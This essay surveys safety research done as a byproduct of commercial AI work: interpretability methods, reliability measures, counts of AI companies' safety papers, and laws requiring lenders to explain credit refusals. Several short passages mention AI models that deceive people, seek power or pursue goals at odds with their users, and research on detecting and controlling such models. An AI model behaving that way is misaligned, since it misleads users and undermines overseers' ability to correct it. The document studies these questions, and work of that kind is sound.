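# Safety work as a byproduct of commercial AI research: interpretability and reliability

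## What byproduct safety work is

Byproduct safety work is research that people do for commercial reasons, or to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable, and that also reduces risk from AI. A lender may study its credit model because customers ask why they were refused credit. A software company may try to stop its chatbot from inventing refund rules because wrong answers cost money. Neither aims to make AI safer in general, but methods developed for such purposes can also help people catch an AI system that misleads its users or stop one that is about to do damage. Dedicated safety work is research people choose because they expect it to reduce risk from AI, whether or not it makes money. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply.

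Commercial and safety interests overlap especially in interpretability and reliability. Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out why a model produces its outputs, including by studying its internals. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user or developer intends. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for US policymakers, treats interpretability as part of AI safety, but much of its case for funding the field is that agencies will not adopt systems they cannot predict and that the United States could lose its technological lead.

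### Motive and effect

The motive for a piece of research is separate from its effect on risk. Either motive can go with either effect, which gives four combinations.

Pretraining, for example, means training a model on a large general body of data before adapting it to a particular task. Developers do it to make models more accurate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that it also helps models withstand unusual inputs and helps people spot hazards, so a capability motive led to a safety benefit. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a risk of permanent ruin for humanity.) Some other capabilities research brings little benefit of this kind. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch gave research areas ratings he described as subjective. Research that trains several AI systems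 to interact by trial and error got two out of ten for helpfulness. Critch expected it mainly to help companies run fleets of fast-reacting machines, which might endanger people.

Research motivated by safety also varies in how much it advances general capabilities. Anomaly detection trains a model to flag inputs unlike its training data, and Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can improve it without making the model much more capable in general. Some researchers also pursue learning user preferences as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model smarter. In *Safety isn’t safety without a social model*, Critch argues more broadly that no technical field, including AI safety, helps humanity in itself, because the outcome depends on who uses its ideas and how.

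Motives are often mixed and hard for outsiders to read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, lists among the field's goals both watching AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and improving how models train and run. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that also serves capabilities. A reply to the post treats such incentives as a small part of the explanation and gives more weight to chance, such as which directions appeal to a laboratory's research leaders and which good researchers happen to be free.

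"Risk from AI" also covers a wide range, from self-driving car failures to human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch recalled hearing many people deny that self-driving car navigation is really AI safety. People worried about human extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Work can reduce one of these risks and do little about the other. Self-driving cars need models that stay dependable in unfamiliar conditions, but Critch rated research on this problem at one out of ten for its help against extinction-scale harm.

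### Looking inside a model

Much early interpretability research used models simple enough for a person to read, such as decision trees. As models grew, researchers turned to attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a single decision. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have looked for the internal mechanisms that let a model handle a whole class of problems.

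A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Developers design the training process, but the meanings of the activations emerge from it, and nobody decides them in advance.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often treat the pattern as a direction, a fixed list of how far each activation moves up or down when the concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the claim that networks represent some concepts as directions, but in some models this isn't true of every concept.

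A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property off a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Imagine a model with only three activations, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and a probe for French with weights 0.5, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 3. The probe reports French when

$$0.5h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3 > 3.$$

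Suppose a French sentence produces the activations 1, 2 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 5, which is above the threshold. An English sentence that produces 3, 0.5 and 1 gives 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the probe classifies it as not French. To find the weights, researchers label sentences as French or not French, record the activations for each, and adjust the weights and threshold until the probe's outputs match the labels. A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

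A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and it depends on how well the labelled examples define the concept. It also detects only correlation. If the French probe works, the activations contain information about language, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

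Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to split activations into many features, few of them active at a time. Its encoder converts the activations $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature, scales each direction by its strength and adds them up to produce an approximate copy, $\hat h$. A common training rule is to make this quantity as small as possible:

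$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The squared difference penalises a poor copy, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For the three-number model above, an autoencoder might hold ten directions and rebuild the French sentence from two of them, perhaps "French" and "question". The autoencoder needs more directions than the model has activations because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has activations if most concepts are absent at any moment. People, or other AI models, then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and propose a name for it.

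The autoencoder's copy loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

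### Reliability, and how it differs from safety

Engineers expect more of a reliable system than a good average score. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that still applies to the current system. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The system has failed even though no single part seems to have broken. They also count it as a failure when a system reaches a right answer through invalid reasoning, and as a success when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person.

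In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into measurements for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds. They test whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, handles faults and rephrased instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it fails. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, find the success rate $p$, and average $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and one that solves every task half the time are both 50% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. Only the first agent's user knows which tasks to give it. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose substantially.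 Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but their consistency hardly changed.

When failure itself causes the harm, as with a car's brakes, more reliability means more safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A success probability $p$ has $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four, and each additional nine makes failure ten times rarer. Systems used at large scale need many nines. Critch calculates that for even a 55% chance of getting through a million operations without some disaster, each operation has to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%.

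But a system can also cause harm by doing its job perfectly. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces chemicals very reliably while polluting the land around it. A gun that works every time is safe to fire in an empty desert but deadly in a crowded mall. Conference slides by Leveson (2019) add the battery fires on Boeing's 787, where the software met all its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. The aircraft shut down various electronics, including ventilation, and the crew could not redirect smoke out of the cabin.

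A more reliable AI system can also be more dangerous. A model that writes working malware nine times out of ten is more reliable for the criminal using it, and more dangerous, than one that succeeds once in ten. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals at odds with its user's. They also leave harm out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

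### Safer than what?

A new model may do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika think general capability can both help and hurt safety, since a smarter model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. They therefore want researchers to judge safety work by its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities, rather than by a safety score alone. In these terms, differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what rising general capability would bring anyway.

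Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate differential progress by plotting image classifiers by accuracy and by skill at anomaly detection. The two tend to rise together among ordinary models. If five extra points of accuracy normally bring two extra points of detection, a method that adds both in those amounts makes no differential progress, but a method that adds two points of detection without changing accuracy does. Goals that sound like pure safety can also include general capabilities. For example, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

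One proposed goal is to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio". Taken literally, this ranks a tiny safety gain with no effect on capabilities above a safety gain ten times as large that advances capabilities slightly. An alternative is to score a project as $S - xC$, where $S$ is the safety gained, $C$ the capability gained and $x$ the harm that each unit of capability does. The score then depends heavily on $x$, and researchers disagree about its value. Commercial value is a further complication. A fix that stops a model from confidently stating falsehoods may leave its general abilities unchanged but make it much easier to sell, which draws more money into AI.

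The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the good it does beyond what would have happened without it. If a rival would have published the same technique three months later, the earlier publication gave people three extra months to use it. Critch scored each research area's neglect separately from its helpfulness, and an area can score high on one and low on the other. Interpretability got eight out of ten for helpfulness, but Critch expected its neglect to fall from six out of ten in 2020 to two in 2030. Robustness to changing conditions was already less neglected, because technology companies cannot roll out AI products without it.

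A project can do well against one baseline and badly against the other. An advance in honesty is differential progress, but it has little counterfactual value if three laboratories were all about to publish it. A large capability advance that only one team could have made may bring safety gains that nobody else would have produced, but no more than capability advances usually bring.

### Three questions for each case

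Whether the work is a byproduct or dedicated safety research depends on why the funder pays for it. The motive may be a sale, a legal duty, a company's reputation or an engineer's need for a better tool.

A probe measures a property of a model without changing it, while a training method changes how the model behaves, so evidence that one works is little reason to think the other does.

Both baselines are needed to work out what changed for safety that would not have changed otherwise. The change can be indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika give credit to research that makes a safety feature cheaper, since cost affects whether later designers include it. Critch describes a route through law and public pressure. Once researchers have published a way to meet a demand on AI companies, the companies find it harder to claim that the demand can't be met.

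## What AI companies have reason to study, and what they publish

AI companies rarely explain publicly why they fund one line of safety research over another, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from what the companies publish and what they stand to gain. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists fund research that companies were likely to leave undone, rather than research that companies would do anyway.

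### Eighty papers from 2022 to 2024

The team searched the three companies' websites by hand and ran an automated search for preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal) with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers, dated January 2022 to July 2024, that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They read each paper's title and abstract, assigned it to the best fit of eleven research areas, and used a language model to check their choices.

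The last column of this table condenses what they thought a company could gain from each area.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Possible gain for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful products |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Easier hiring, readiness for rules on explanation, better-designed models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Access to high-stakes markets |
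| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Little, and fixes could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | More dependable products |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's neural networks) | 2 | 3% | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Fewer embarrassing leaks, easier compliance with privacy law |
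| Model organisms (models built to misbehave so that people can study them) | 1 | 1% | Little, and results could alarm the public |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | AI agents that work well together |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do if its aims were bad) | 0 | 0% | Possibly, being able to use such a model at all |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and a company could expect some return from each of them. Further down the table, the number of papers matches companies' incentives less closely. Delaney and colleagues thought honesty research would be extremely valuable to companies, because customers want models that don't invent facts, but they found only three papers on it. They note that companies might keep such work to themselves because it improves their products. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to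 test, since a low count could mean either that a company has little reason to do the research or that it has a good reason to hide it.

A count of zero papers also doesn't show that companies did no work in an area. Google DeepMind, for example, had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and it had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. The study's search missed this kind of work for reasons such as a title without the right keywords or a first author who worked elsewhere. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, asked why the study hadn't listed control among the areas likely to stay neglected. The study predicts that companies will take up control research if outsiders show that it works, since it doesn't conflict with their interests.

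### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial motives for each area: a better reputation, easier dealings with regulators, and more useful products.

They expected reputation to matter only a little for interpretability, because most customers never see the results. But impressive work can help a company hire engineers and researchers, who do see them.

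Regulation could give a company reasons both for and against working on interpretability. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require explanations for certain AI decisions, and a company that understands its models would find such rules easier to meet. Delaney and colleagues also imagine a rule forbidding driverless cars from considering pedestrians' demographics when planning for a crash. A carmaker would struggle to prove compliance without a way to examine what the system computes. A tool for doing so would make the rule harder to resist, through the legal route Critch described, so companies might worry that progress in interpretability will bring burdensome regulation sooner. But if the rules are coming anyway, the company with the best tools gains an advantage over its rivals.

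Delaney and colleagues offer this worry as a possibility and give no example of a company that held work back because of it. Their similar worry about model organisms seems stronger. A company that has shown how its own kind of model can learn to deceive people gives regulators evidence to act on, and a court may be more likely to find the company negligent if something later goes wrong.

Interpretability research may be useful to AI companies because people can improve a system more easily when they understand it. Delaney and colleagues expected this benefit to be indirect and hard to predict, though possibly large.

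Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis. All three companies began with reducing large-scale AI risk as an important aim, but it was unclear how that aim would affect their choice of research areas, and it might weaken as the financial stakes grew. The omission matters most for interpretability. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of "17" interpretability papers, although their own table lists 19. The smaller total may be left over from an earlier version, which missed some papers because of a coding error. On either total, Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind face much the same customers and regulators, so they should have published on a similar scale if general commercial incentives explained the interest in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues concede that Anthropic's history and values may be the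 better explanation.

### Little research on products in use

Companies also learn about safety from the products they have already released. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied how much of that knowledge reaches the public. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model's judgement, to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

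Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, against 22 for university papers. The companies concentrated their safety work on making models behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. They left most research on ethics and bias to the universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for topics that become pressing once people use a product, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. These topics appeared in only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies had produced about six papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. Neither group had a paper in this category on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots, although the chatbot company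 Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Strauss and colleagues' explanation is largely commercial. A company has logs of how people use its product and where the product fails, but publishing what it learns from them could put off customers, attract regulators or help people who are suing it. Outside researchers who would publish don't have the logs. Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about existential risk, which they think leads researchers to treat the model itself as the danger and neglect the finished product's effects on its users.

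The counts fit this explanation but don't establish it. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share of papers on these topics was only two percentage points higher than the companies'. Missing data may explain the universities' low figure, but then part of the companies' low figure could also have an innocent cause.

The work on accuracy, which covers hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors, does suggest a commercial influence. The companies published 24 papers on it and the universities published 28. Since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, and the universities published 53. A customer who gets wrong answers may stop paying, whereas much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never bought the product. The counts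 are small and come from a keyword search, but they are what one would expect if companies mainly studied the failures that cost them sales.

### What the counts miss

The biggest gap is unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Delaney and colleagues list further reasons not to publish: sharing a safety technique that also makes models more capable would help competitors, describing a defence could help attackers, and writing papers takes time.

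These reasons affect some areas more than others. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while robustness research can show attackers how to get past a company's safeguards. So the 24% for interpretability probably overstates its share of the safety research that the three companies actually did, and the 13% for robustness is probably too low.

A newer count has the same problem. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, by Lennart Finke, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, published up to 2025. Finke had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and perhaps risen slightly at Google DeepMind. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that the count left out. Anthropic's apparent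 decline may therefore be partly due to where it posts its work.

Another reader objected that the important figure is the share of work on the most advanced language models that goes into safety, and that companies publish little of their work on those models. Finke expected successful results to be published after about six months. The reader replied that frontier developers rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work. If that is right, counting publications cannot show how a company divides its effort between safety and capabilities.

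Counting also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. In the LessWrong discussion of the Delaney study, one contributor called counting a "crude" way to measure the value of a company's safety publications. The Future of Life Institute instead asked seven expert reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including technical safety research, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Even so, the reviewers questioned how much companies rely on interpretability, because "detection is not prevention". A company can publish many interpretability papers and still be unable to stop the behaviour it finds. The index urged Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

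### Amodei's commercial case

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly makes a commercial argument for interpretability. He writes that businesses keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because developers can't fully limit what a model will do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, as with mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain. Amodei argues that better interpretability would open up these markets. He says Anthropic will try to use it to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations highly, and tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest in interpretability themselves. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups at the time.

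Most of the essay is about safety, though. Amodei wants a check-up for AI models, like a brain scan, that would be very likely to reveal a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was confident that the full check-up would exist within five to ten years but feared that extremely powerful AI would arrive first. Just before the passage about competitive advantage, he urges companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He seems to be using competition to draw rivals into work that he wants them to do for other reasons.

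A commercial product has to give someone refused a mortgage an accurate account of one decision, but a safety check for deception has to cover a huge range of situations and catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for. A company could therefore sell explanations of single decisions for years without coming close to developing the check-up that Amodei describes.

Amodei also opposed making such scans compulsory for now, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. His objection depends on the tools being immature, so it gets weaker as they improve. Delaney and colleagues thought this sequence might make companies nervous, but Amodei still wants the tools to improve quickly.

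### Why interpretability attracts money and people

Researchers disagree about how much of interpretability's popularity is due to its commercial value. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares the field to the US space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post argues that examining the inside of a neural network similarly lets a company find where the model is inefficient and improve it.

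Some commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget and that a similar amount went on spacecraft, which were of little use for nuclear weapons. Others doubted that interpretability had much commercial value. One thought that nobody had yet used it to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened without it, and that this might even count against it when companies decide what to fund.

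The timing of interpretability research also fits poorly with the idea that commercial demand is the main reason for its popularity. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the topics of safety papers across the field. Interpretability and other attempts to understand models made up 55.9% of those papers in 2020, before chatbots were a big business, and 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, work on robustness, defences, limiting capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18% to 60%, which the paper connects with the spread of chatbots. If commercial demand were the main reason, interpretability's share should have grown with the industry. Instead, the industry's growth seems to have drawn researchers towards attacking and protecting its products. This is only modest evidence, because the figures cover the whole field and not just company staff, and the shares are unstable in years with few papers.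 Interpretability research could also have grown in absolute terms while its share fell.

One commenter's simpler explanation is that interpretability makes for good projects. A researcher can define a problem, make progress on it and find out fairly soon whether an idea works. The commenter said that most alignment research that could help with far more capable AI lacks these advantages and is miserable to work on. This was partly a criticism, since the field may be studying what is easy to work on instead of what would help most. Another commenter added that interpretability seems less strange to academics who haven't spent years thinking about AI risk. Amodei recommends the field to academics because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power.

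Career prospects may also draw people to interpretability research, which teaches the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer. One commenter was confident that this training attracts a substantial fraction of young alignment researchers. The same commenter thought that companies like to sponsor such work because they know how to judge it and because the people they hire may later move to commercial projects. A sceptic found it plausible that individuals choose interpretability to build their skills, but doubted that Google DeepMind hires them in the hope that they will switch to commercial work. Someone else asked whether people who already enjoy engineering instead choose interpretability because it suits them. The post's author later stood by most of its argument but acknowledged that the replies had raised other reasons for the field's dominance, including job training and how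 easily companies can evaluate the work.

The remaining explanation is the convictions of the people who do the work and run the companies. The sceptic about hiring agreed that commercial incentives drive a large part of what AI companies call safety research, and that this part does almost nothing to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But the sceptic guessed that direct commercial benefits explain less than half of the funding for company staff who focus on that risk. Anthropic's history also suggests that convictions matter. Amodei recalls that Chris Olah, who started one of the first systematic efforts to understand neural networks from the inside, pursued it at Google and then at OpenAI. When Olah, Amodei and others founded Anthropic in 2021, they made interpretability central to the company, about two years before it released a chatbot.

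## Explaining credit decisions because the law requires it

The law requires lenders to explain why they refuse people credit, so they have a publicly documented reason to study their models, while AI companies' reasons are hard to establish. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) cites research on financial institutions that gave explainable AI high priority, with legal requirements among the main reasons for their internal rules on it. Górski argues that firms have much less motivation without such a law. Respondents to one survey about AI tools for legal work cared more about effectiveness than explanation.

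### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since the 1970s it has also required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must name the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. It cannot simply tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score.

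Courts have found two purposes in this duty. Lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or point out a mistake. But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. If a model marks applicants down for the age of their car, the lender must disclose that factor, even if the applicants can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

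A lender may be unable to tell why its machine learning model refused someone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if it prevents them from giving such reasons. The CFPB warned in a footnote that tools for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

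The CFPB went further in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Many lenders used its sample form, which lists common reasons, and the agency told them not to tick the nearest reason if it was inaccurate. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, the lender would probably break the rule by citing "insufficient projected income", even if it considered profession a guide to future income.

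The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* list records. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cites a general policy against issuing guidance and doesn't dispute the circulars' reasoning. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, because the circulars only interpreted existing law, but the regulator no longer endorses its statement that a complicated model is no excuse for failing to do so.

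Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to give them a way to correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### The European right to an explanation

European law requires a fuller explanation. The leading case began in Austria, where a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to provide in practice.

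The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every computational step meets this standard. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) adds that the firm can't simply refuse by claiming trade secrecy. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

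The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, and gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. But this right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive governs consumer loans instead. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. An applicant can ask for a comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of any automated processing, and for a person to review the decision. The directive's right applies whenever automated processing of personal data plays a part, while the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, although the Court of Justice has read that requirement broadly.

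### Dividing a score among its inputs

To give reasons, a lender has to work out how much each piece of information about an applicant affected the score. This is simple with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each input, but harder when inputs interact, for instance when a large debt matters less for someone with a high income.

Many organisations use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a credit model, the inputs are the members and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. SHAP, a widely used software tool, estimates these values.

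Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 on income, debt and late payments, and the lender approves anyone with at least 60. A typical applicant scores 70. An applicant with a high income, a large debt and several late payments scores 51, so the lender refuses. To explain the 19-point difference, the lender runs the model on every mixture of the two people's data:

| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | Score |
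|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Income | 76 |
| Debt | 50 |
| Late payments | 59 |
| Income and debt | 62 |
| Income and late payments | 65 |
| Debt and late payments | 39 |
| All three | 51 |

Switching to the applicant's debt lowers the score by 20 points if income stays typical, but by only 14 if the model already has the applicant's high income. The Shapley value averages these effects over every order in which the lender could switch the inputs. For input $i$ it is

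$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already switched to the applicant's values, and $v(S)$ is the resulting score. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or holds both other inputs, and 1/6 when $S$ holds one of them. For debt, this gives

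$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac13(50-70) + \tfrac16(62-76) + \tfrac16(39-59) + \tfrac13(51-65) = -17.$$

The same calculation gives +9 for income and −11 for late payments. The three values add up to −19, the difference between the two scores.

With three inputs, the exact calculation takes eight runs of the model, but with 30 it would take more than a billion, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of mixtures. It also usually averages over several reference applicants instead of using one.

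### From contributions to a list of reasons

The lender drops income, which helped the applicant, ranks the remaining inputs by the size of their effect, and puts each into words. The notice might give "debt too high" as the first reason and "recent late payments" as the second. When a lender relies on a credit score, a separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a similar ranked list of the factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four.

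The list depends on both the model and the reference applicant. If the lender compared the refused applicant with someone who earned much more, income could get a negative value and appear on the notice, even though the model and the refusal were unchanged. Both lists would be calculated correctly, but they would give the applicant different impressions.

The Shapley values also don't tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. With a typical debt, the applicant would have scored 65, enough for approval. That is a gain of 14 points, although debt's Shapley value is −17. The Court of Justice's suggestion calls for this kind of what-if comparison, known as a counterfactual explanation.

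An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. US law requires explanations of credit decisions to be accurate, so an unfaithful one in principle breaks the law. But an applicant sees two short phrases and cannot check them against the model. A lender can therefore send a notice that looks proper without knowing whether it is faithful.

### Who used the explanations

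For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so came from about 20 companies, universities and non-profits and described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have been more interested in explanation than most.

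The most common technique was to score each input's importance, usually with Shapley values. The main users were the engineers who built the models, followed by specialists such as loan officers. Applicants and customers seldom saw the results. One organisation explained credit-risk models for financial institutions, whose risk analysts used the Shapley values before a launch to check that the model relied on the information a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the values. The organisation did not yet show them to applicants but hoped to eventually.

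Interviewees kept explanations inside the organisation for several reasons. The explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data. Some were too slow to compute while a customer waited, and some could expose private data. In a few organisations, senior managers pushed for explainability and it became a formality.

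The engineers' use was closer to safety work. At a company that analysed video of drivers' faces, engineers found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Such a detector could fail on a driver who isn't smiling, and its accuracy on ordinary test videos might not reveal the problem. No law required the company to explain its cheek detector, so the legal duty accounts for only part of the demand for these tools.

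More recent work suggests that refused applicants still get little they can use. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish between helping people change their circumstances to get a different decision and helping them show that the decision was wrong. If an explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, that suggests the model makes mistakes about people like the applicant, but this refusal could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the problem affects counterfactuals and two other common methods, though they don't analyse SHAP.

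They identify better grounds for overturning a decision: the lender had wrong information about the applicant, ignored important evidence, or could have used an equally good model that would have approved them. Colorado's right to see and correct data helps with the first, without requiring the bank to interpret its model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier legal scholarship, that even an accurate account of what drove a decision isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything.

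### Acceptable explanations of discriminatory models

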